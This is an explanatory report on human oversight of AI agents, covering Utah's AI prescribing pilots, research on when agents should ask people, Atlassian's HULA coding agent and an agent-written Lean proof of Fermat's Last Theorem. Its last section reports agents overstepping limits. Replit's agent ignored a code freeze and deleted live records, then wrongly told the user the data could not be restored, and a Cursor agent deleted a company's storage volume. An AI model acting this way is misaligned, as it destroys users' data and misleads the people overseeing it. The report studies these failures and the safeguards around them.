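In October 2026 Utah allowed another company, Nolla Health, to go further and issue new prescriptions. Patients with mild to moderate acne send photos of their face in different lighting and answer questions about their health. The AI then recommends a treatment to apply to the skin. Nolla's clinicians handle anything stronger, such as tablets. The price is $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

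| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing 30- to 90-day prescriptions | Choosing a new acne treatment |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to about the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage slightly differently, as covering roughly the next 500 patients. If there were no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the serious-error rate would be 3.0% after the first 100 patients and about 0.6% after another 400, or 0.5% after another 500.

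Nolla's thresholds are lower even though its AI has a harder job in one respect. It has to recognise the condition from photos and choose the first treatment, while Doctronic's patients already have a diagnosis and a drug that a clinician chose. The lower thresholds are defensible because a poor choice of acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrong heart drug. But they also leave more room for errors that affect only some patients, such as those with a rash that resembles acne.

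Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can reveal many faults, but the first 100 live patients will show how well the system handles bad photos and incomplete answers. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. The acne results do not cover the new patients or risks that these steps would add.

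The state appears to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. It included members of the medical board in developing the pilot. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's contract with Nolla, forbids terms of service that limit the company's liability for medical harm, and Nolla had to submit its terms for review before launch. The contract also provides for outside auditors that the office has vetted.

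Nolla checks in with its patients every week and refers those who do not improve to a clinician. These check-ins can reveal a bad prescription that looked reasonable to the reviewing doctor, as long as patients keep answering.

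## Research systems in which agents decide when to ask a person

Doctronic's system escalated 28% of renewal requests to doctors, and the company can tune it to escalate fewer. Researchers have tried to calculate when an agent should ask a person, or to train agents to decide for themselves. Their evidence comes from simulations and laboratory studies, many of which use a language model in place of the person who answers.

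### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the cost of the person's time:

*L*₀ − *L*₁ > *c*

*L*₀ is the expected loss if the agent takes its best action now. *L*₁ is the expected loss if it hears the person's answer before acting, averaged over the answers the person might give. The cost of asking is *c*. Decision theorists call *L*₀ − *L*₁ the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

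Suppose the insurer's agent is 90% sure that a €1,000 claim is valid, and a wrong decision loses the full sum. Acting without asking has an expected loss of €100. If the claims officer is always right and takes three minutes to check, at a cost of €2, the agent should ask. For a €15 claim, the expected loss is only €1.50, so the agent should not ask. If the officer is right only 95% of the time, asking still reduces the expected loss on the larger claim to €50. If the officer is right 90% of the time, the same as the agent, asking does not reduce the expected loss.

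Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule with a language model in *Value of Information*. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is and proposes a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. It then predicts the replies and works out how much each would improve its decision. In a guessing game where a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10, the rule scored 14.14. The best fixed confidence threshold scored 11.49, because it required the same confidence for an animal as for a diagnosis. Across four kinds of task, the rule equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

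An agent can also act first and accept a correction later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option when calculating whether to ask. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the system often calculated no benefit from asking first. This makes sense for a draft email but not for a bank transfer. On household planning tasks, where the system could not count on corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Language models played the users, so the results show that the calculation works when replies are prompt and relevant.

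### How bad confidence estimates defeat a threshold

A simpler and more common rule is to escalate whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level. This works only if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence. Suppose the insurer's agents make 50 errors in 1,000 claims and escalate the 100 claims with confidence below 90%:

| | Errors mostly have low confidence | Errors look like correct answers |
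|---|---|---|
| Claims escalated | 100 | 100 |
| Errors among them | 40 | 5 |
| Errors that nobody reviews | 10 | 45 |

The officer has the same amount of work in both cases. If the agents overstate their confidence by a steady amount, the insurer can measure the gap and raise the threshold. But if the agents are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, no threshold will separate the two. Doubling the number of escalations would then catch only about ten errors, no better than picking claims at random.

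The value-of-information rule accounts for the cost of an error, but it relies on the same estimates. If an agent is right 90% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time, it will put the expected loss on a €100 claim at €1 instead of €10. If the officer's time costs €2, the agent will not ask because it expects to lose less than that.

More reasoning does not necessarily help agents decide when to ask a person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. The agents may have resolved some ambiguities correctly without asking, but they did worse than the system that calculated the value of each question.

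### Dividing one person's time

A question can be worth asking on its own and still not deserve the person's next ten minutes. Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, propose a formula for choosing among several possible interventions. Their system has four agents that build small programs for writing scientific documents. One specifies the next program, one writes it, one checks it and one stores it for reuse. A person can guide any of them before or after it works. The formula is:

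maximise Σ *S*ᵢ*X*ᵢ, subject to Σ *t*ᵢ*X*ᵢ ≤ *T*, *M*ₖ ≥ *R*ₖ and *X*ᵢ ≤ *I*ᵢ

- *S*ᵢ is the predicted benefit of intervention *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the time it takes the person.
- *X*ᵢ is 1 if the person makes the intervention and 0 otherwise.
- *T* is the total time available.
- *M*ₖ is the probability that agent *k* succeeds at its task, and *R*ₖ is the lowest acceptable probability.
- *I*ᵢ is 1 if something has signalled a need for guidance and 0 otherwise.

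Suppose the person has 10 minutes and three interventions have been flagged:

| Intervention | Benefit | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

If the system takes the most valuable intervention first, it chooses A, which leaves two minutes unused and gives a total benefit of 8. B and C together fill the 10 minutes and give 9. Ranking by benefit per minute does not decide between A and B, because they are tied. The system has to compare combinations, which is easy for three interventions, and standard algorithms can handle many more.

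The reliability threshold can change the answer. If A concerns an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at a task that requires 90%, the person should choose A even though the total benefit falls to 8. The printed formula does not quite express this, because the condition *M*ₖ ≥ *R*ₖ does not include the choice of intervention. In the text, Daull and colleagues call for guidance when an agent's reliability falls below its threshold. If A and B both concerned such agents, they would together take 13 minutes, so the system should hold one task back until the person has time.

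In their own system, Daull and colleagues set the signals for guidance by hand or with simple rules, so their experiment tested human guidance more than the formula. The ten participants were real people, mostly without expertise in language models. The output was scored on how closely it resembled an existing document. In one-hour sessions, the average score was 36.8 for full automation, 33.5 for human guidance throughout, and 46.9 for fifty minutes of guidance followed by ten minutes of automation. Each average comes from only three runs.

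Participants helped most by supplying facts the agents could not work out, such as which databases they could use and where to find the login details. Mistaken early advice also spread through the later steps. This suggests asking people early, but about facts they know.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that can search old records for an answer, ask the shared person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds an existing answer half the time. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to about 17%, and after two to 10%, so at some point it becomes better to ask.

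An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking a person early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each agent separately cannot always give the best order of questions, because answering one question delays all the others. Their method estimates those delays by comparing pairs of tasks. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard asking rules.

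However, the calculations assume that the system knows the chances of success and that the person's answers are always correct. A later test used real language-model agents on purchasing tasks, but with scripted answers instead of a person. The results are good evidence about scheduling, but they do not show how well a tired manager would answer.

According to Wang and colleagues, OpenTable can change the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short. The asking rule supports escalating less at such times, to a point, because a busy person's time is more valuable. But in a common-cause event such as the insurer's flood, the agents may also be less reliable than usual. Escalating less would then shorten the queue but let more errors through.

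### Magentic-UI: planning, interruption and approval

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is a research prototype that browses websites, runs code and handles files for a user. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Magentic-UI* (2025), an orchestrator assigns steps to three main agents, one for each of these activities. It also treats the user as a member of the team. A task proceeds like this:

1. The orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before the agents start.
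2. The user can pause the agents at any time, take over the browser and hand it back. The orchestrator can also ask the user for help, but its instructions tell it to try the other agents first.
3. Before each action, a program called the action guard decides whether the user must approve it.
4. The user receives the result and can inspect the steps that led to it.

The action guard relies on labels that developers give to each type of action. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or pay for a holiday, so a separate language model assesses each click, and the system asks for approval only if the model flags it as risky.

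Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, calculations and reading files. They compared the agents working alone with agents that had help from a simulated user:

| Help available | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger language model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
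| The same model as the agents, with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The low rates of asking understate how much help the agents received. With the best-informed simulated user, the agents completed about 35 more tasks than they did alone, but they asked for help in only about 16 tasks. The simulated user also commented on plans before the work began, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks when the agents had failed to give one. A real person would have needed time for both. The notes on each task came from a human-written solution, and despite precautions the simulated user revealed the answer in up to 6% of the tasks that the agents finished.

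The experiment therefore shows that useful information can improve the agents' results, but not how much of a person's time this would take or whether a person would have the information. People working without the system score about 92% on GAIA, so the assisted agents were still far less accurate than a person doing the whole job.

In a separate study, 12 real users each used the system for an hour. They supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences, and most wanted to let tasks run in the background. They welcomed approval requests before payments, but half thought that adding an item to a shopping basket did not need one.

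Participants varied widely in how carefully they checked the agents' work. One examined the code and every screenshot, while another noticed that the agents had taken the aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said "I'm just gonna trust it". A third accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. The study did not measure whether participants made the results more accurate, but it revealed behaviour that the simulated users had not been designed to show.

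### HILA: training agents to solve or defer

Magentic-UI's developers wrote its asking instruction by trial and error, because they had no record of when an interruption would have been right. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, instead train agents to make this choice. Their system, HILA, was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It usually has three agents, which work on a problem for three rounds. In each round, every agent chooses one of three actions:

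- Evaluate: endorse a solution that another agent has proposed.
- Create: write a new solution.
- Defer: ask the expert and adopt the expert's answer.

A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. Creating a solution carries a small penalty, and deferring to the expert carries a larger one, between 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time and the penalty for deferring is 0.3. Deferring then earns 0.65 points on average, so it beats endorsing another agent's solution only if that solution has less than a 65% chance of being correct. This works like the asking rule, except that the developers choose the penalty to get good results rather than deriving it from the value of anyone's time.

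The training has two parts. In the first, a program tries the available actions in the same situation, compares their rewards and makes the better ones more likely. In the second, the agents train on the expert's worked solutions so they learn to solve similar problems without asking.

In the main tests the agents ran on a small Llama 3 model, and the "human expert" was GPT-4o-mini, a stronger language model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

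| Problems | Best fully automatic team | HILA before training | After training when to ask | After both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 84.9 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 20.5 | 33.3 | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| General knowledge | 69.9 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 73.6 |

The fully trained HILA beat the best automatic team on all three, and also on programming and a harder mathematics test. But on both kinds of mathematics in the table, HILA had most of its advantage before training. That advantage came from access to a stronger model, which the automatic teams did not have, and learning when to ask added little by itself.

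The expert's worked solutions made a clearer difference. After both parts of the training, the agents deferred in 17% of decisions on school mathematics, down from 29%, and in 5% of those on general knowledge, down from 19%. The trained model also did better when it worked alone and could not ask anyone. Yang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the agents learned from the solutions, but weaker evidence that they learned to recognise when they needed help.

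A further experiment used answers that 20 doctoral students had recorded in advance. Whenever an agent deferred, the system looked up one of these answers. The problems included extra cases in which the agents disagreed or most of them were wrong, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

| | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 95.0% | 97.5% | 88.0% |
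| Agents that could ask the students | 78.7% | 61.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 88.3% | 46.7% | 87.3% |
| Agents that could ask GPT-4o | 77.3% | 33.3% | 67.3% |

The students made better experts than GPT-4o, especially in competition mathematics. But the students and GPT-4o each did better alone than the agents that could consult them. The agents evidently failed to ask in many cases where the expert would have been right. Pairing agents with students might still be worthwhile if it saved enough of the students' time, but the experiment did not measure that.

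The agents also made poor use of help they had not requested. They solved 65.8% of the competition problems when given the students' full solutions at the start, with GPT-4o available for later questions. The students' pooled answers were right 97.5% of the time. Unless pooling greatly raised the students' score, the agents must have abandoned many correct solutions.

The students' recorded answers are better evidence about human knowledge than a model's answers. But the students never saw the agents' work or decided whether to trust it, and nobody had to wait for them. The experiment therefore measures what their knowledge adds but omits most of what an overseer does.

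### When people joined in the planning and execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 real people working with a single agent built on GPT-3.5, an old model. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups: one could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action, one could do both, and one could do neither.

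All the participants worked on the same six tasks. Three are especially informative, and the table gives the percentage of correct results:

| Task | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges, flawed plan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Trip to Japan, good plan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Changing alarms, good plan | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

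In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Participants who could edit the plan sometimes fixed this by splitting the step. Those who noticed the missing transaction during execution could not add it then. In the trip task, the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, so checking its actions helped.

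The alarm plan was already correct, so editing could not improve it. Among participants who could edit only the plan, its average quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 out of 5, and correct results fell from 95% to 75%. By the insurer's arithmetic, these participants repaired few errors and spoiled a substantial share of correct outputs. Across all six tasks, the differences between the four arrangements were not statistically significant.

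Three tasks began with plausible but flawed plans, and between 79% and 97% of participants who could not edit them trusted the plan to produce the right result. The plans were neatly organised and covered most of the request. One participant said they left most of them unchanged because "they looked fine". The agent completed one of these tasks correctly 78% of the time despite the flaw. Participants trusted the currency plan almost as much as the plan for that task, but the currency plan always failed without changes.

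Taking part did not make people better at judging which plans to trust, and it increased their workload and lowered their confidence. To address this, He and colleagues suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task first, so that the person can see what each step would do before deciding whether to change the plan. A simulation would have exposed the missing currency transaction.

These results suggest that tests with a simulated person can overestimate or underestimate human help. Mozannar and colleagues call the gains in their simulation a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could also step in, but they sometimes made a good plan worse, so a real user may add less than the simulated one did. In HILA's competition mathematics, however, real people's answers helped far more than those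 of GPT-4o, the simulated person.

Zou and colleagues warn that simulated people often fail to reproduce how much real people vary. Simulations still make it easy to compare rules for when an agent should ask a person, since researchers can test every rule against the same replies. But researchers have to test real people to learn how many errors an overseer catches and how many correct outputs the overseer spoils.

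The participants in the study by He and colleagues were online workers who earned a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and no real money or travel depended on their decisions. Engineers who approve agents' plans at work, as at the software company Atlassian, know the subject better and have more reason to read the plans closely.

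## Atlassian's coding agents: an engineer approves the plan and the code

Atlassian makes Jira, a program that teams use to record each feature to build or fault to fix as a work item. In 2024 the company gave some of its engineers a system called HULA, which reads a work item, plans the change and writes the code. An engineer must approve the plan before HULA writes any code, and must approve the code before colleagues review it. Over two months engineers tried HULA on 663 work items, and 56 of them led to new code in Atlassian's software.

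*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports how many work items passed each stage in routine use. Most of the researchers work at Atlassian, so the company was largely evaluating its own tool.

### One work item from description to merged code

Suppose a work item asks for tests of a function called add_subfigure, an example that appears in the paper. It passes through HULA like this:

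1. The engineer selects the work item and the code repository it concerns, and can add details to the description.
2. The planning agent reads the description and the existing code, then lists the files that need changing. The engineer sees the list and can correct it.
3. The planning agent writes what to do in each file, such as "Add tests for the add_subfigure method". The engineer can edit this plan, ask for a new one or approve it.
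4. The coding agent writes the changes. Compilers and linters, which are programs that look for errors in the form of the code, check the result. The agent revises its work until it passes or runs out of attempts.
5. The engineer sees the proposed changes to each file, and can ask for another version or turn them into a pull request, a formal proposal to add changes to the shared code.
6. Other engineers review the pull request in the usual way. If they accept it, someone merges it into the main code.

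The two agents do not exchange messages. Both can read the work item and the repository, and the coding agent works from the approved plan. Magentic-UI also starts with a plan that the user must accept, but HULA adds a full review by colleagues at the end. HULA's agents only propose changes, whereas some coding agents with access to live systems have deleted databases.

### Results on past tasks, without an engineer

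Before the wider rollout, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran HULA without human feedback on two sets of completed tasks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as expected). The other was a set of 369 of Atlassian's own work items. HULA ran on GPT-4, now a very old model.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Atlassian's work items |
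|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct files found | 86% | 30% |
| Tasks with exactly the right list of files | 84% | 15% |
| Tasks that passed all the unit tests | 31% | No tests available |
| Tasks with code very similar to the human version | 45% | 30% |

Atlassian's tasks were harder than those in the public set. The median description had 75 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 295 in the public set, while the human solution was almost six times as long. Atlassian's engineers settle many details in meetings and chats, so a work item may contain only one line, and HULA had no access to what they had agreed elsewhere.

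The similarity figures are rough because GPT-4 judged the similarity, and correct code can look quite different from the human version. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2025) report that HULA later passed the tests on 37.2% of the public tasks. They also warn that the AI judge's scores fluctuate too much to detect improvements of one or two percentage points. The public benchmark has since lost much of its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

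### Results in use, with an engineer

Atlassian first tried HULA with 45 engineers, then expanded access from 260 people in July 2024 to 2,600 by mid-September. They could have used it on more than 22,000 work items but chose it for about 3% of them.

| Stage | Work items | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 663 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer requests a plan | 663 | | 100% |
| HULA produces a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
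| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| HULA produces code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Engineer opens a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Colleagues accept it and the code is merged | 56 | 59% | 8% |

More work was dropped after HULA had produced code than at any other stage. Engineers declined to approve 94 plans, but they opened no pull request for 281 sets of finished code. Reviewing the plan stopped some bad work early, but approval was a poor predictor of whether the code would be usable.

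Not all 281 were failures. An engineer could move the code to a separate branch and finish it by hand, and the count may not include that work. Engineers also reject code for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change of priorities. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from coding agents reflected clear agent failures.

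Still, HULA produced about nine plans and seven sets of code for engineers to look at for every merged change. If an engineer spends three minutes on each plan and ten on each set of code, that comes to about 95 minutes per merged change, before colleagues review anything. That time is worthwhile if the change would have taken a day, but not if it would have taken an hour, unless the engineers also got some use out of the code they didn't propose.

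The figures do not show how much the engineers improved HULA's work. The engineers chose which tasks to try and could add missing details, so the difference between the benchmark and deployment results is meaningless. The count also ends at merging, so it gives no error rate for the 56 merged changes.

### What the engineers thought

In September 2024, 109 engineers answered a survey. All of them had got as far as generated code at least once, so the survey left out people for whom HULA had always failed before that point.

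- 71% agreed that HULA had found relevant files, and 41% that the planned changes accurately matched the description.
- 61% found the code easy to understand and modify.
- 33% agreed that the code solved their task.
- 67% disagreed that it was complete and fully addressed the task.

The 41% seems inconsistent with the 82% of plans that engineers approved. Some engineers probably corrected the plan before approving it, and others may have approved a plan they doubted to see what code it produced. An approval in HULA's records therefore doesn't prove that the engineer thought HULA's plan was right. To find out, an auditor would also need to see the edits.

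The most common complaint, in 25 of 88 written answers about challenges, was that the code did the wrong thing. Incomplete changes came up in another 17. Compilers and linters cannot prevent these problems, because code can be free of formal errors and still not do what was asked.

In 14 answers, engineers mentioned the effort of writing a detailed enough description. A few thought this encouraged good documentation, but it also moves work from writing code to explaining it. In another 14 answers, engineers complained about the workflow, especially how hard it was to return to an earlier stage. An engineer who discovers from the code that the plan was wrong needs to be able to change it. *Waypoint* (2026), a newer tool for reviewing plans, lets the engineer comment on particular parts and have the agent revise them, but only before coding begins.

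Of the 83 engineers who described benefits, 24 mentioned saving time or effort and 18 mentioned getting simple tasks done. The study did not time their work, so the reported savings are the engineers' own impressions.

HULA had merged about 900 pull requests when Atlassian published *Introducing HULA*, compared with the 950,000 that the company's engineers submitted in 2024. Atlassian now sells a coding agent called Rovo Dev. According to *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, repositories that adopted Rovo Dev merged 19% more pull requests a month than similar ones that did not. Teams chose whether to adopt it, which weakens the comparison. Atlassian says it has not yet measured quality rigorously, including how often the changes cause failures once they are in use.

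### Agent-written code in 2026

Newer models are much better than GPT-4, but they still struggle to complete large changes in established software. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from mid-2026 on 43 real tasks from company software, with 750 requirements that experts had checked. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 78 out of 100 on average but fully delivered only six of the 43 tasks (14%). Agents often left out part of a component they built, or failed to connect it to the rest of the program.

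The models still did worse when information was missing, averaging 75.0 when the task document stated most requirements directly and 56.8 when they had to infer more than half. The document's length made little difference, so spelling out what the software must do should help engineers with HULA's problem more than writing longer documents.

Passing the tests does not guarantee that people will accept the code either. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written changes. The Decoder reports that they would have refused to merge about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. But these maintainers also approved only 68% of the human-written changes they were shown, all of which their projects had already merged. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR expresses its results relative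 to that 68%.

Engineers seem to have adapted by keeping tasks small, which also makes the changes easier to review. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only short, well-defined tasks when working on important company software.

### The burden on reviewers

An agent can write a change in minutes that a person may need an hour to understand. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports that by June agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the code-hosting site. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Between the periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the number merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

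Faros AI has a commercial interest in such findings, and other things may have changed at these companies over the same period. Treude and Baltes add that some engineers now review code while talking to the agent, which leaves no trace in the pull request. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review, but for the same reason, the share that nobody examined could be lower.

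Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Most wanted evidence that someone had tested the AI-written code, an explanation of its purpose and a person who would take responsibility for it. They did not want to reject such code outright. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. That is a modest increase per change, so the number of changes probably adds more to reviewers' workload.

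The worst problems are concentrated in a few projects. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning worthless AI output. Only 76 repositories had any, and two of them received 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 335 in July 2026. The true number is almost certainly higher, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them.

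Some projects have responded by limiting who may contribute. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its maintainers, and the terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. This protects reviewers' time but also shuts out newcomers who might have become maintainers.

Companies can also use agents as reviewers. Atlassian credits its AI reviewer with shortening pull request times by 30.8%. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. This may be true for small changes that agents nearly always get right, since a reviewer can spoil correct code, but it is much less convincing for large changes. By the insurer's arithmetic, even a poor reviewer who repairs 20% of faulty changes and spoils 5% of correct ones lowers the error rate whenever more than 20% of changes are faulty. The best model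 of mid-2026 left 86% of its large company tasks incomplete.

*Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) proposes that an agent should carry out a task only if a named person is accountable for validating the result. HULA's approval gates roughly follow this rule, although Ronanki has not tested it. A named engineer with too many pull requests to read lacks the time to check them properly, like the claims officer with 30 seconds per claim.

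### When a program checks every step

In formal mathematics, software can do most of the reviewer's job. Lean is a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng.

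The proof has 13 million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 13 working years to read it. Nobody has to, because Lean checks the logic, but people still supplied several things:

- **The goal.** People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Software confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Without this check, the agents might have proved something slightly different.
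- **The mathematics.** The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from 1995 and built on Mathlib and other people's Lean code.
- **A way to work together.** Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's research group that records which statements depend on which others.
- **Priorities.** Peng occasionally told the agents which part to do next.

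The agents also checked one another's intermediate statements and caught several false ones. A false statement they missed would have wasted time, but Lean should not have accepted a proof of it.

In November a team of 1,000 agents with a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's steering. Martin explains that the agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones). They also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September project had already proved. People assigned one agent to lead and the other 999 to help. Much of the planning was therefore already done, so the two running times are for different tasks.

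Lean checks the proof but not what the agents do to the computers they use. Anthropic kept each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment without internet access, and a separate program checked every command before it ran.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company used a fault in Lean to "prove" the theorem from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed part of the fault within about three hours and the rest within five days. Anthropic also had two external programs check its own proof, which makes a fault in one checker less likely to go unnoticed.

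### Why clinics and law firms cannot do the same

Lean works because people can state exactly what the agents must prove, and the computer has everything the checker needs. But a medical note may leave out the most important fact. If Amy Zhang had not mentioned the vomit that looked like coffee grounds, a program could have confirmed that her treatment plan followed from the note, but the plan might still have been dangerous. In law, a witness may be lying or a contract may be missing a page.

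The standard for a correct answer is also less precise. Whether a company took "reasonable care" depends on a judge's view of the circumstances, and a higher court may disagree. Doctors can follow a patient's progress, but a patient who gets worse after one treatment might have done no better with another. Often a program could not mark such decisions right or wrong, even later.

Software can check parts of this work automatically, such as whether a dose exceeds the recommended maximum, whether a drug has known interactions or whether a court decision in a legal brief exists. It cannot reliably settle whether the patient needs the drug or whether the decision supports the lawyer's argument. Ordinary programs fall in between, because tests can check many things a program should do, but someone has to think of the tests and write them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that tests can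 reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none.

A hospital or law firm could run such checks first, so that its staff have more time to examine the facts and make judgements. It would need to show reviewers clearly what the software had checked, since a reviewer who sees only "passed" may assume that the software checked everything.

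## Coding agents that destroyed live data and each other's work

Unlike HULA, some coding agents can run commands on the systems that customers use, where a mistake takes effect before anyone reviews it. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company.

Both incidents happened in real use, and the accounts come from the people who lost the data and the companies whose services they used. Each incident involved only one agent, so neither provides evidence about how agents work together. But they show what protects a live system when an agent disregards an instruction, which matters just as much for a team of agents.

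### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days using it to build an app for the community. He had put the project under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent's instructions included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

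The agent still had the technical access to do what these warnings forbade. Replit used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. This was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to the documentation.

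The agent also wrote a confession, which Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes: "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it". Such statements made the incident famous, but they are poor evidence of its cause. A language model composes its explanation after the event, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data still existed.

NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised a refund and an investigation. Within days the company began giving each app separate databases for testing and live use. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but pointed out that they still did not enforce a code freeze.

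According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, and that change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. The agent can therefore no longer delete live data on its own, but a user who approves a change without reading it could still lose data.

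### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 do a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what followed:

1. The agent ran into a login problem (a "credential mismatch") and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
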